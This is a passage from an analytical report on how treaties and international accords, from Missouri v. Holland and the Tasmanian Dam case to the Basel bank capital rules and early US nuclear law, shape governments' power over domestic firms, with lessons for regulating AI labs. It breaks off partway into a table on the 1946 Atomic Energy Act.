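A second district court also ruled against the act, and the Justice Department was unwilling to press the matter in the Supreme Court. President Wilson's diplomats negotiated with Britain, which acted for Canada. In a 1916 treaty, the two countries agreed on closed seasons and promised to adopt the necessary measures or propose them to their legislatures. Congress then passed a new statute in 1918.

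In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Missouri challenged a federal law that carried out a treaty to protect migratory birds. The state argued that Congress could not use a treaty to acquire a power that the Constitution had left to the states. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by a vote of seven to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not delegate, could not settle the question because the Constitution expressly gives the federal government the power to make treaties. If the treaty was valid, Congress could pass any law necessary and proper for carrying it out. Holmes added that the birds crossed borders, that only joint action with another country could protect them, and that the treaty did not "contravene any prohibitory words" in the Constitution.

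This case nearly passes the three-part test. A faction in Washington wanted the rule, and courts, states and hunters were in the way. Root's advice is unusually direct evidence that politicians saw a treaty as a way around a domestic obstacle. It is less certain that the treaty changed the outcome, because the Supreme Court never ruled on the 1913 act and Holmes declined to say whether the lower courts had been right about it. The government's own lawyers also argued that federal powers over property and interstate commerce would have supported the 1918 statute without a treaty.

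The ruling gave Congress more power over the states. It gave Wilson no power over Congress, which still had to pass the statute.

Opponents tried to reverse the decision by amending the Constitution. Under the Bricker Amendment, a treaty would have become domestic law only through legislation that would be valid without the treaty. The Senate rejected the amendment in 1954.

### Australia and Canada

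Australia's High Court reached a similar result in the Tasmanian Dam case of 1983. Tasmania's state-owned electricity company, the Hydro-Electric Commission, wanted to dam the Franklin River. The company was so independent that it publicly criticised the state cabinet for choosing a different site. Doug Lowe, the premier who had tried to spare the river, asked the federal government in September 1981 to nominate the area for the World Heritage List. His party removed him two months later. A UNESCO committee listed the area in December 1982. By then a new premier, Robin Gray, had begun work on the dam.

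Bob Hawke's Labor Party won the federal election of March 1983 after promising to stop the dam. His government issued regulations within weeks and passed a statute in May, relying partly on Australia's duties under the World Heritage Convention. The High Court upheld them by four votes to three. The majority held that the federal power over "external affairs" supports any law that is reasonably appropriate and adapted to carrying out a treaty obligation (Beech-Jones, *Franklin Dam*, 2025). The minority feared that such a broad reading would upset the balance between the federal government and the states.

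The treaty gave the federal government legal power, but the government used it only after an election brought Hawke to office. His predecessor, Malcolm Fraser, could have relied on the same convention and listing. Instead, in January 1983, Fraser offered Tasmania $500 million to postpone the dam and build a thermal power station, and Gray refused.

The same four judges also held that the federal power over trading corporations allowed Parliament to forbid the company's construction work. That ruling alone would have stopped the company, though Tasmania might then have tried to build the dam itself. Beech-Jones, now a High Court judge, thinks the ruling on corporations arguably mattered more in the long run than the one on the treaty. He cites the constitutional scholar Leslie Zines, who observed thirty years after the case that federal governments had made little dramatic use of the treaty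 power because other powers usually worked "with less fuss".

In Canada, by contrast, treaties did not give the federal Parliament power over provincial matters. In 1935 Parliament passed laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to carry out international labour conventions, although the provinces normally controlled such matters. The Supreme Court of Canada split three to three on the laws in 1936. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck them down in 1937 in the Labour Conventions case.

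The Canadian constitution gave Parliament power to carry out treaties between the British Empire and foreign countries. Lord Atkin held that this clause did not cover conventions that Canada had joined on its own behalf as a newly independent state. The executive could sign such a convention, but the legislature that ordinarily controlled the subject had to pass any laws needed to carry it out. If the federal government had won, it could have taken over any provincial subject by signing an agreement about it, the tactic Root had recommended in Washington.

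A treaty on a provincial subject can therefore give the Canadian government more opponents to satisfy. Federal policy is not to ratify a treaty that affects provincial or territorial legislation until every jurisdiction has indicated its support, according to Laura Barnett (2021), in *Canada's Approach to the Treaty-Making Process*. Ottawa is still answerable abroad for what the provinces do. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, it agreed to compensate a forest products company for actions by Newfoundland and Labrador. Some lawyers, including Strom and Finkle in 1993, have asked the Supreme Court of Canada to overrule the 1937 decision, but the rule still stands. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty wherever its duties fell within provincial powers.

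### Promises that need a statute

American law also limits what a treaty can do once the government has made it. Courts apply "self-executing" treaties as law without a further statute. "Non-self-executing" treaties bind the United States towards other countries but create no domestic duties until Congress passes implementing legislation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows why this distinction matters. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 arrested Mexican nationals about their right to contact their consulate. It held that American courts had to review their convictions, even where the prisoners had raised the issue too late under state rules. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment. Texas refused to reopen the murder conviction of José Medellín,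 one of the 51.

The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. The United Nations Charter says that each member "undertakes to comply" with judgments of the international court. Chief Justice John Roberts read those words as a promise that the political branches would act in the future, and Congress had passed no law to carry it out. Because the treaties were non-self-executing, only Congress could turn them into domestic law, and Bush's attempt to do so alone put his power "at its lowest ebb". He could still comply with the judgment by any other means that the Constitution allowed.

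Texas executed Medellín that August. The case met the first two parts of the test because the president had wanted the measure and a state had blocked it. It failed the third, even though the commitment was binding and the United States was plainly in breach.

Many clauses in AI agreements would probably have the same problem. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) notes that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the Biden administration signed, obliges each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". Under Roberts's reasoning, this is a promise to act later. Even if the Senate approved the convention, a lab would have no new duty under that clause until Congress passed a law, and a government could argue from the word "maintain" that its existing laws were enough.

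### A chemical weapons law and a burned thumb

A broadly worded implementing statute may not reach as far as its text suggests. To carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that made any use of a chemical weapon a federal crime. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law.

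In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand. The majority avoided the constitutional question by interpreting the statute. It required a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes, which states normally punish, and found none. It also reasoned that an ordinary speaker would not call what Bond had used a chemical weapon.

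Three justices would have gone further and held that the treaty power gave the federal government no authority to punish Bond, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* explains. Their view did not prevail, so *Missouri v. Holland* remains the law, but a government that relied on it alone would be taking a risk. The Court did not consider whether the power over interstate commerce could have supported the prosecution.

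*Bond* is a weak defence for a company that trains models in one state and sells them worldwide. It would matter more to a hobbyist who altered an openly available model at home. If Congress wanted a law implementing an AI treaty to reach such a person, it would have to say so clearly.

### Decisions that treaty members take later

AI changes quickly, so a treaty on it might let its members revise technical limits every year without ratifying each change. A federal appeals court considered a similar arrangement in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, phased out the pesticide methyl bromide but let its members agree on exemptions for critical uses. The members' decisions approved an exemption for the United States and told governments to take account of existing stockpiles. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental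 group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more new production and use than those decisions permitted.

The court ruled for the agency. It held that the members' decisions were political commitments, not law that an American court could enforce. Treating them as law would have meant that Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body. That would raise serious constitutional doubts, and the judges found no sign that Congress had intended to do so.

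A yearly decision by treaty members to lower the computing power allowed for training a model would therefore not automatically bind American labs. Congress could direct an agency to write such decisions into its own rules. Without that instruction, a president could ignore the new limit, and would need to find authority in an existing statute to enforce it. Environmentalists lost the 2006 case because the executive did not want to be bound by the members' decisions, and the court would not treat those decisions alone as binding.

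### Executive agreements and state law

The best precedent for overriding a state law with an international agreement that the Senate has not approved is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). Germany had agreed with President Clinton that its government and companies would pay 10 billion marks into a foundation for victims of the Nazis. In return, Clinton promised to urge American courts and states to treat the foundation as the only place for such claims. California took a tougher line with a 1999 law that required insurers doing business there to disclose the policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their licences.

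Five justices held that the California law could not be enforced because it obstructed the president's policy of settling claims through voluntary cooperation, even though the agreement contained no clause displacing state law. The four dissenters would have required a clear statement in the agreement itself that it overrode such laws.

Five years later, *Medellín* narrowed the precedent. The Court described its earlier cases as concerning one limited practice, in which presidents settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals. Presidents had long done this, and Congress had known and not objected. Presidents have no comparable history of regulating software companies by executive agreement.

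### What the executive must report

Congress has some protection against secret promises. The Case-Zablocki Act, passed in 1972 after senators learned of undisclosed military commitments in Asia, requires the executive to send Congress the text of international agreements other than treaties. An amendment that took effect in September 2023 extended the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments". These include joint statements and similar documents that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, and any others that the leaders of the foreign affairs committees request in writing.

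Every month, the State Department must now give Congress the texts of the agreements and qualifying instruments the government has concluded and explain the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

These duties reduce the information advantage that Moravcsik described, but only after negotiations end. Congress receives the text but gains no vote on it. Canada's government, by contrast, normally puts treaties before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, although Laura Barnett notes that a vote there has no legal force.

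The American act has two gaps that matter for AI. Its rules on non-binding instruments exempt those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so a joint statement on military AI might never reach the foreign affairs committees. The act also applies only to dealings with foreign parties, so it does not cover the agreements under which American labs let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine models before release.

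### What a president could do to AI firms

| Commitment | Power over AI firms | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty | Firms must obey the duties in its text; criminal penalties and spending still need a statute | Displaces state laws that conflict with it |
| Non-self-executing treaty with a statute | Whatever the statute provides | Displaces state laws that conflict with the statute or that it expressly overrides |
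| Executive agreement without Congress | Ordinarily only powers that the president already has | Doubtful outside the settlement of claims |
| Joint statement | Only powers that the president already has | None by itself |

Congress would rarely need a treaty to pass the statute in the second row. Since the 1930s, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to regulate most business activity under its power over interstate and foreign commerce, and frontier labs sell to customers in every state and many countries. Congress could therefore license labs, inspect them or require audits without a treaty. The treaty power might add a little authority, for example to ban keeping a dangerous model for private use. It would matter more if the Court narrowed the commerce power again.

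Presidents already have considerable power too. In June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block access by non-US citizens to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). It needed no international agreement for this. The White House also considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but the order it issued that month made participation voluntary. A joint statement with allies would not have given it the authority to make the review compulsory. At most, the statement would have given officials who favoured compulsion another argument, much as the Bonn pledge did for Carter's economic advisers.

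A treaty can also influence how courts read existing laws. American courts have long tried to interpret ambiguous statutes so that they do not conflict with international obligations. Canadian courts take a similar approach, and in one deportation case the Supreme Court of Canada held that officials should have considered a convention on children's rights that Parliament had never written into law. A regulator with an unclear statute might use a ratified AI treaty to support a stricter reading. The treaty would not help if the statute plainly withheld the power, and Congress can override a treaty within the United States by later passing a conflicting law.

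### State AI laws

Much of the binding law on frontier models in the United States comes from the states. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and CSIS reports that Illinois has approved a bill that also requires outside evaluations. A treaty or federal statute that set a minimum standard would probably leave all three states' rules in place, because a lab could comply with both sets of rules. One that set a maximum standard, or declared its own rules exclusive, would displace stricter state rules.

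Some officials favour displacing state AI laws for reasons unrelated to safety. The Trump administration has opposed those it considers burdensome, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court. If a president signed an international agreement favouring light regulation, the task force could cite *Garamendi* and argue that California's AI law obstructed American foreign policy. The argument would be weak after *Medellín*. The insurance law in *Garamendi* dealt with policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, over which the president was already negotiating a settlement, whereas the AI law requires companies to disclose their own safety practices.

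Congress could remove the doubt by displacing the state laws itself, but that is politically difficult. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. A treaty with the same effect would need the votes of 67 senators.

### Rights that a treaty cannot remove

*Reid v. Covert* (1957) turned Holmes's remark about "prohibitory words" into a firm limit. An agreement with Britain allowed American military courts to try, without a jury, the wives of servicemen stationed there. The Supreme Court held that the government could not try a civilian for murder this way. Four justices wrote that no agreement with another country can free Congress or the president from the limits in the Constitution.

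McBride and Thierer worry that other countries might press the United States to give up free speech protections in the name of AI safety. A treaty could not legally override those protections. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on signs criticising foreign governments near their embassies, although the government argued that the ban helped fulfil a treaty duty to protect the dignity of embassies. Courts would probably also strike down a treaty rule that banned models from expressing particular opinions.

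How far the First Amendment protects the training or release of a model is less clear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, accepting that the government was concerned about data collection, not the content of videos. Limits on computing power or duties to test models for weapons knowledge would be easier to defend on similar grounds. Labs would have a better case against duties to publish opinions about their products, since courts are wary of compelled speech.

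In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires safety inspectors to get a warrant to enter a business whose owner refuses them, though they need less evidence than police do for a criminal search. Some industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms and mining, have less protection. AI has no such history, so a treaty's inspectors would probably need either the firm's consent or a warrant procedure written into the statute.

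Property rights would more often raise the cost of a rule than prevent it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. A lab could make the same claim if inspectors leaked the details of its models. But the government can sometimes restrict how owners use their property without compensating them. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in Native American artefacts objected to rules that banned the sale of objects containing feathers from protected birds, even if the birds had died before the law protected them. Some of the rules rested on the same statute that Holmes had upheld in 1920. The Court found that the government owed the traders nothing, because they could still keep, give away or exhibit the objects. A ban on selling access to an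 existing model would be much like the ban on selling feathers, but a government that seized the model would probably have to pay for it.

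## Case history: bank capital rules agreed in Basel

American bank regulators have raised standards at home by using a commitment much looser than a treaty. In 1988 the bank supervisors of twelve countries agreed on how much capital an international bank must hold, and no legislature ratified the accord. This case resembles the AI problem more closely than the migratory bird case does, because the regulated banks were large, expert companies that warned of losing business to foreign rivals.

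### Eight dollars for a company, four for a home

Most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors and other creditors. Capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. Bankers usually want less capital than supervisors do, because the same profit on less shareholder money is a higher return. Governments protect depositors, who then have little reason to check what risks a bank takes. An article from the Cato Institute describes capital rules as a solution to the problems this safety net creates.

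The accord came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors that meets in Switzerland. It set a minimum of 8 percent of a bank's assets after weighting each asset for risk:

required capital = amount lent × risk weight × 8 percent

A $100 loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent, so the bank needed $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage had a weight of 50 percent and required $4. Government bonds from the richer countries had a weight of zero and required none. At least half the capital had to be the most reliable kind, such as ordinary shares and published reserves. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

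The accord was an agreement among regulators and had no legal force of its own. Still, more than 100 countries wrote it into their banking rules, and the European Union made it binding on members through directives, according to the Bank of England's *International Financial Regulation and Stability*. Quillin points out that the accord spread without an enforcement mechanism. Drezner attributes the Basel Committee's authority to a general recognition that it can set global standards.

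### From the debt crisis to the accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American countries followed. The nine largest American banks had lent the region about 176 percent of their capital, so a complete default would have ruined them. The Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the IMF, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many legislators saw the request as a rescue for careless banks. Congress approved the money in November 1983 but attached conditions in the International Lending Supervision Act.

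The act instructed the three federal banking agencies to set minimum capital levels and let them enforce those levels in court. The agencies were the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). This settled a legal doubt, because earlier that year a federal appeals court had overturned the comptroller's order that one bank hold more capital. The act also told the Fed's chairman and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

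That last instruction was a response to the banks. According to the Cato Institute article, they objected that their Japanese rivals held less capital, so Congress linked higher requirements at home to an international agreement.

A hypothetical example shows why the objection was serious. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 15 percent and creditors accept 5 percent. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $6 of capital and $94 of borrowing must earn $5.60 to pay both. A bank that uses $3 of capital and $97 of borrowing needs only $5.30. If their other costs are equal, the second bank can undercut the first by 0.3 percentage points, which is a lot in lending to large companies.

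In 1985 the American agencies required every bank to hold total capital of at least 6 percent of its total assets. The requirement did not depend on risk, so a bank needed as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a loan of the same size to a struggling oil company. It needed none for promises to lend in the future, which did not appear on its balance sheet. The Fed proposed a risk-based measure in January 1986. American banks again complained that foreign banks would not be subject to it. Meanwhile, talks in Basel moved slowly because each country defined capital differently.

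Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, then turned to the Bank of England, which already weighted assets by risk. Officials from the two countries worked out a common standard in private and announced it in January 1987. The two governments controlled entry to New York and London, where every large international bank needed to do business, so they could apply the standard to foreign banks that wanted to operate there.

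Before the announcement in January 1987, Japan's banks could have kept their thin capital if the Basel talks collapsed, but afterwards they risked losing access to two markets. Japan negotiated, and won the right to count 45 percent of banks' unrealised gains on shares towards the less reliable half of their capital. West German officials had wanted a stricter definition of capital but did not get it. The committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988, and the American agencies issued their rules in January 1989.

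### Why the regulators went abroad

Scholars agree on most of this sequence but disagree about what drove it. In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (1989), the political scientist Ethan Kapstein argued that new financial instruments had made national rules largely ineffective for monitoring global banks. A supervisor who acted alone would push business abroad without making the system safer, so supervisors had a common interest in acting together. On this reading, the accord resembles the reassurance between states that Barnett wants for AI, and it need not have given any government power over its own banks. Kapstein later gave more weight to American and British power.

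Oatley and Nabors (1998) argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the accord offered no joint gains. In their account, American voters wanted the banks to pay for the crisis and the banks did not want to, so politicians imposed the same rule on foreign banks, which let them satisfy the voters while shifting income from Japanese banks to American ones. Oatley and Nabors concluded that the other governments agreed only after the United States had used its market power to take away the option of keeping the old rules.

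The pressure on Japan fits this account better than Kapstein's, but it is less clear that the costs moved to Japan. In a 1996 study of share prices, the economist John Wagster found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained during the negotiations, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Share prices during Tokyo's boom of the late 1980s are an awkward guide to who bore the costs, and a government can try to redistribute income and fail. The concession on unrealised gains also made the rule cheap for Japanese banks to meet until the stock market fell in 1990.

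David Singer, another political scientist, focused on the regulators. In his account, a regulator needs to keep the financial system stable without making domestic firms uncompetitive, and the legislature will interfere if it fails badly at either. After a crisis, the regulator needs stricter rules, but these can put domestic firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. When no domestic rule can satisfy both demands, the regulator seeks an international one. *The ‘ebb and flow’ of transatlantic regulatory cooperation in banking* describes this dilemma as the literature's main explanation for why American and European officials cooperate.

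Singer's version has the advantage of also explaining failures to agree. In 1992 the American securities regulator refused to join a common capital standard for securities firms. On Singer's theory, it had little reason to join because it faced neither a collapse of confidence nor serious foreign competition. His account also comes closest to cutting slack, since the bank regulators wanted to keep control of the rules and avoid orders from Congress. It explains less well why Congress ordered them to negotiate.

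The readings overlap, since a regulator could have wanted stability, fair competition for American banks and freedom from Congress all at once. The difference matters for leverage because, in Oatley and Nabors's account, the government bargained with its banks rather than defeating them, offering to restrict their competitors if they accepted a restriction themselves.

### The accord and the three-part test

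The case easily meets the first part of the test, since Volcker and the other regulators wanted banks to hold more capital. It is harder to show that it meets the second part, because the banks opposed a rule that applied only to them but could not veto it. Congress had given the regulators the necessary power in 1983, and they had already used it in 1985. The accord therefore gave them no new authority over American banks, but it did give them an answer to the banks' best argument, which was that foreign banks did not face the same rule.

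The effect on the outcome was also mixed. The 1985 rule and the accord compare as follows for a loan of $100:

| Type of loan | Capital under the 1985 rule | Capital under the 1988 accord |
|---|---|---|
| To a company | $6 | $8 |
| Mortgage on a home | $6 | $4 |
| To the US government | $6 | $0 |

A bank with equal amounts of company loans and mortgages needed the same total capital under the old and new formulas. The comparison is rough, because the accord defined capital more strictly and covered promises to lend. These changes mattered most to the large international banks that had resisted a purely American rule. But a small bank that held mostly mortgages and Treasury bonds needed less capital under the new formula.

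American banks held more capital by the mid-1990s, but the accord was only one possible cause. Investors had watched Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, collapse in 1984, and a 1991 statute required regulators to step in early when a bank's capital fell. At most, this sequence supports the conclusion that the accord made a risk-based rule politically easier and probably brought it sooner. Without an agreement, the Fed could still have imposed its 1986 proposal, though the banks would have had a good reason to ask Congress to stop it.

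### The banks' turn

Banks soon found ways around the accord's crude risk weights. A loan to the safest company required as much capital as a loan to a risky one, so banks sold the safe loans and kept the risky ones. They also argued that their own statistical models measured risk better than the committee did. The committee began revising the accord in 1999 and finished the new version, Basel II, in 2004.

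Basel II let the largest banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much they would lose if it did, then enter those estimates in a formula that gave the capital requirement. Other banks could use a simpler method based on credit ratings. Under that method, a $100 loan to a company with a top rating required $1.60 of capital.

Large international banks had lobbied for the use of models through their association, the Institute of International Finance. The committee consulted widely, but few people outside the industry could comment on the mathematics. Lall (2014) examines the Basel II and Basel III talks as contests among private interests with unequal bargaining power, and finds intense conflict both among banks and between banks and regulators. The theory predicts this danger when firms have better information and regular access to the negotiators.

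In 2005 the American agencies tested the new method on figures from 26 banks. Required capital would have fallen by about 15 percent overall, and by more than a quarter at half of the banks. The FDIC resisted cuts of that size. The agencies kept an American minimum, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and does not depend on the models. They also limited how fast requirements could fall. They issued the final rule in December 2007, and the financial crisis began before any American bank had moved fully to the lower requirements. A domestic rule that the accord did not require thus gave more protection than the accord itself.

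Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who later became a Fed governor, argued in *Banking on Basel* (2008) that supervisors would struggle to check their own banks' models under Basel II, and would find it even harder to tell whether foreign supervisors were being lenient. The original accord's simple weights were poor measures of risk, but anyone could apply them. Basel II gave up some comparability between banks, which had been the point of a common standard.

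### The last part of Basel III

After the crisis, the committee agreed on higher requirements, known as Basel III. In 2017 it added a final part that limited how far models could reduce a bank's required capital. If the standard method would require $8 billion for a bank's whole portfolio, for example, the models could not lower that figure below $5.8 billion.

The American agencies had helped negotiate this part, but did not propose rules to carry it out until 2023. Their plan went further than the accord in some respects, such as barring banks from using their own models for credit risk. The industry ran television advertisements against it and threatened to sue. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026), critics said the increase in capital requirements would raise the cost of loans and weaken American banks against international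 rivals, while supporters called it crucial for stability. The agencies never adopted the plan.

In 1987, an international agreement overcame the complaint that stricter capital rules would put banks at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. The same complaint succeeded in 2023, even though the rivals' governments had accepted the same accord. This was partly because the American proposal went further than the accord, so banks could attack the excess. Britain and the European Union had also delayed parts of their own rules, partly to see what Washington would do. An agreement overcomes the objection about foreign competition only while companies and legislators believe that other countries will carry it out.

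EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives the projected increases under the two earlier versions, and Bloomberg Government reports the projection for the 2026 package.

| Version | Projected change in required capital | Banks covered by the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | 16 percent increase | Affected bank holding companies |
| 2024 revision | 9 percent increase | The largest, most interconnected banks |
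| March 2026 proposals | 4.8 percent decrease | The biggest banks |

These figures cover different groups of banks and different rules, so they show a change of direction more reliably than its size. The part of the 2026 package that carries out Basel III would slightly raise capital requirements for banks such as Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, but the other parts would more than cancel the increase. Requirements would fall by 5.2 percent for midsize banks and 7.8 percent for smaller ones.

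Banks outside the two largest categories now apply a weight of 100 percent to company loans. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would reduce it to 95 percent. At the 8 percent minimum, a $100 loan would then require $7.60 of capital, down from $8 under the 1988 rules.

The remaining dispute is over the surcharge, the extra capital required of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The United States has long set its surcharge above the Basel minimum. According to *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026), six American banks faced a higher surcharge at home in December 2026 than they would have under the committee's method, and the gap was the largest on record. The Fed proposes to adjust the surcharge for economic growth, and officials said this would bring it closer to international standards.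 They were thus using the Basel accord to argue for a lower requirement, although regulators had earlier used it to raise requirements.

The banks disagree among themselves. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected to a change in how the surcharge treats short-term borrowing, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it.

By early December 2026 the rules were still not final. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), citing the official notice, reports that the Fed's board had scheduled a vote for 10 December. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had led the 2023 effort as head of supervision, opposed the new proposals and called large reductions in capital "unnecessary and unwise".

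This episode fails the third part of the test. In 2023 the regulators wanted the measure, but the banks blocked it despite the 2017 accord. By 2026 the people in charge no longer wanted a large increase in capital requirements. The accord may still have had some effect, since officials who favoured deregulation chose to carry out a version of it instead of abandoning it, though they remained free to offset it with cuts elsewhere.

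### Comment after the deal

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. In banking, regulators have often agreed on the main terms in Basel first, so anyone who objects at the comment stage is asking the agency to depart from a deal with a dozen or more other countries. Critics call this policy laundering, meaning that officials promote a rule in an international body and then adopt it at home as an international requirement. *Intra-Executive Policy Laundering* (Cheung 2017) argues that one agency can also use its foreign counterparts against another American agency.

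Barr, then a law professor, defended the Basel process with Geoffrey Miller in *Global Administrative Law: The View from Basel* (2006). They pointed out that the committee had published three drafts of Basel II, invited comments from anyone and tested the likely effects on banks. National agencies then ran their own consultations, and the results influenced the talks. In 2003, for instance, the committee changed its treatment of expected losses after criticism from the industry. The accord also was not binding until a national authority adopted it. Barr and Miller considered the process imperfect but much more open than its critics claimed.

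Objections at home stopped Barr's 2023 proposal even though regulators had agreed its outline abroad, which shows that domestic comment could change the outcome. But the objections that counted came mostly from the banks, which had the money and specialists to make them, so a process open to everyone can still make officials answerable mainly to the industry they regulate.

Congress tried a different remedy in insurance. States, not the federal government, regulate most American insurers. In 2013 an international body of finance officials asked insurance supervisors to write a global capital standard. State regulators and many American insurers feared that the Treasury and the Fed would accept a European-style standard and then press for it at home.

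Congress responded with a 2018 banking law that required the Treasury and the Fed to push for more openness in the international talks, and to report to Congress and testify about them. Before agreeing to a final standard, they had to study its effects on American consumers and markets and take public comments on the study, but the law gave Congress no vote on the standard. It also created an advisory committee of insurance experts at the Fed.

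The international supervisors adopted their standard in December 2024, after accepting that an American calculation method could produce comparable results. The reporting duties may have strengthened the American negotiators' position, because they could point out that Congress was watching, though the states' control over insurance would have given them much the same argument. The 2018 law gave Congress information earlier than the Case-Zablocki Act does. Most of the experts it brought in knew the industry from the inside, so the law helped companies more than consumers.

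### What carries over to AI firms

AI labs make the same objection as the banks did. A government with a valuable market can help answer it by applying its standard to foreign companies that want to enter. The United States could require safety tests for any model sold there, just as it could require any bank that wanted a branch in New York to hold enough capital. This would put pressure on British or French labs, but less on Chinese labs that can rely on customers at home.

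Congress gave the banking agencies power over capital in 1983, five years before the Basel accord. This order is a warning to anyone who hopes to start with an international agreement. Supervisors could also inspect banks continuously, and banks depended on the government for deposit insurance and emergency loans. American AI officials have no comparable statute for an accord to build on.

Because there are so few frontier labs, inspectors would have far fewer companies to visit than bank supervisors do. But negotiators of an AI agreement would depend on a handful of labs for technical facts, whereas Basel negotiators could draw on the experience of thousands of banks. A general rule for three or four companies is also close to a set of individual orders, so its wording could affect a lab's independence more than a capital ratio affects any one bank's.

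Bank regulators could also measure loans and capital in an agreed unit, money, and had long records of defaults, although they argued for decades about risk weights. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure the danger of an AI model. The computing power used in training is fairly easy to count but is only loosely related to what a model can do. Test results are more relevant, but they depend on which tests the lab runs and how hard it tries to draw out dangerous abilities.

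An AI agreement would therefore have to rely largely on procedures, such as testing before release and reporting accidents. Two countries can both require tests while one accepts far weaker results. A lab could then keep saying that its foreign rivals face easier tests, and its government would find that hard to disprove.

Letting each AI lab define its own measure of risk would repeat the problem with Basel II, because the estimate would come from the company with the most to gain from a low one. American regulators limited that damage by keeping the leverage ratio, a crude rule that banks could not adjust by changing their risk models. A rule that every lab must admit inspectors above a fixed threshold of computing power would serve a similar purpose, even if it covered some harmless models and missed some dangerous ones.

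## Case history: nuclear safeguards and private nuclear industry

In nuclear energy, as in American banking, domestic control came before the international agreement. Congress put the field under government ownership in 1946, and the main treaty on nuclear inspections followed in 1968. The treaty therefore could not have caused the government monopoly, so the useful evidence is what international agreements later added to it.

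### A state monopoly before any treaty

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned private ownership of plants that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. A new Atomic Energy Commission took ownership of all such material in the country and compensated its previous owners. The Act also revoked patents useful only for making the material or atomic weapons. Companies could run government plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission.

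The act also allowed for the country later joining an international scheme. In June 1946, seven weeks before President Truman signed the act, the United States had proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. Under Section 8, any part of the act that conflicted with a later international arrangement would "be deemed to be of no further force or effect", and the commission had to give "maximum effect" to the arrangement's policies. The section covered only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements approved by Congress, so a president could not trigger it alone.

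Section 8 addressed part of the problem that later defeated President Bush in *Medellín*. It directed the regulator to use its existing powers to carry out a treaty's policies, although it gave the regulator no new powers over companies. The clause never had a treaty to apply to, because the Soviet Union opposed the American plan and the talks stalled. An AI statute with a similar clause would let a regulator adapt its rules to a later treaty without asking Congress for a new law each time.

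The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and run reactors under licence. It kept the clause on international arrangements but changed it so that domestic law is overridden by an international arrangement only while the two conflict. That change remains in the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements* (2021). The government continued to own the fuel for another ten years. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, described the law that ended mandatory government ownership as the most significant change since 1954.

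The government was therefore loosening its control over the industry before international inspectors had a general right to visit American plants. Those inspectors would come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

| Year | Step | What changed for American companies |
|---|---|---|
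| 1946 | First Atomic Energy Act | They could handle fissionable material only for the government or with its permission |
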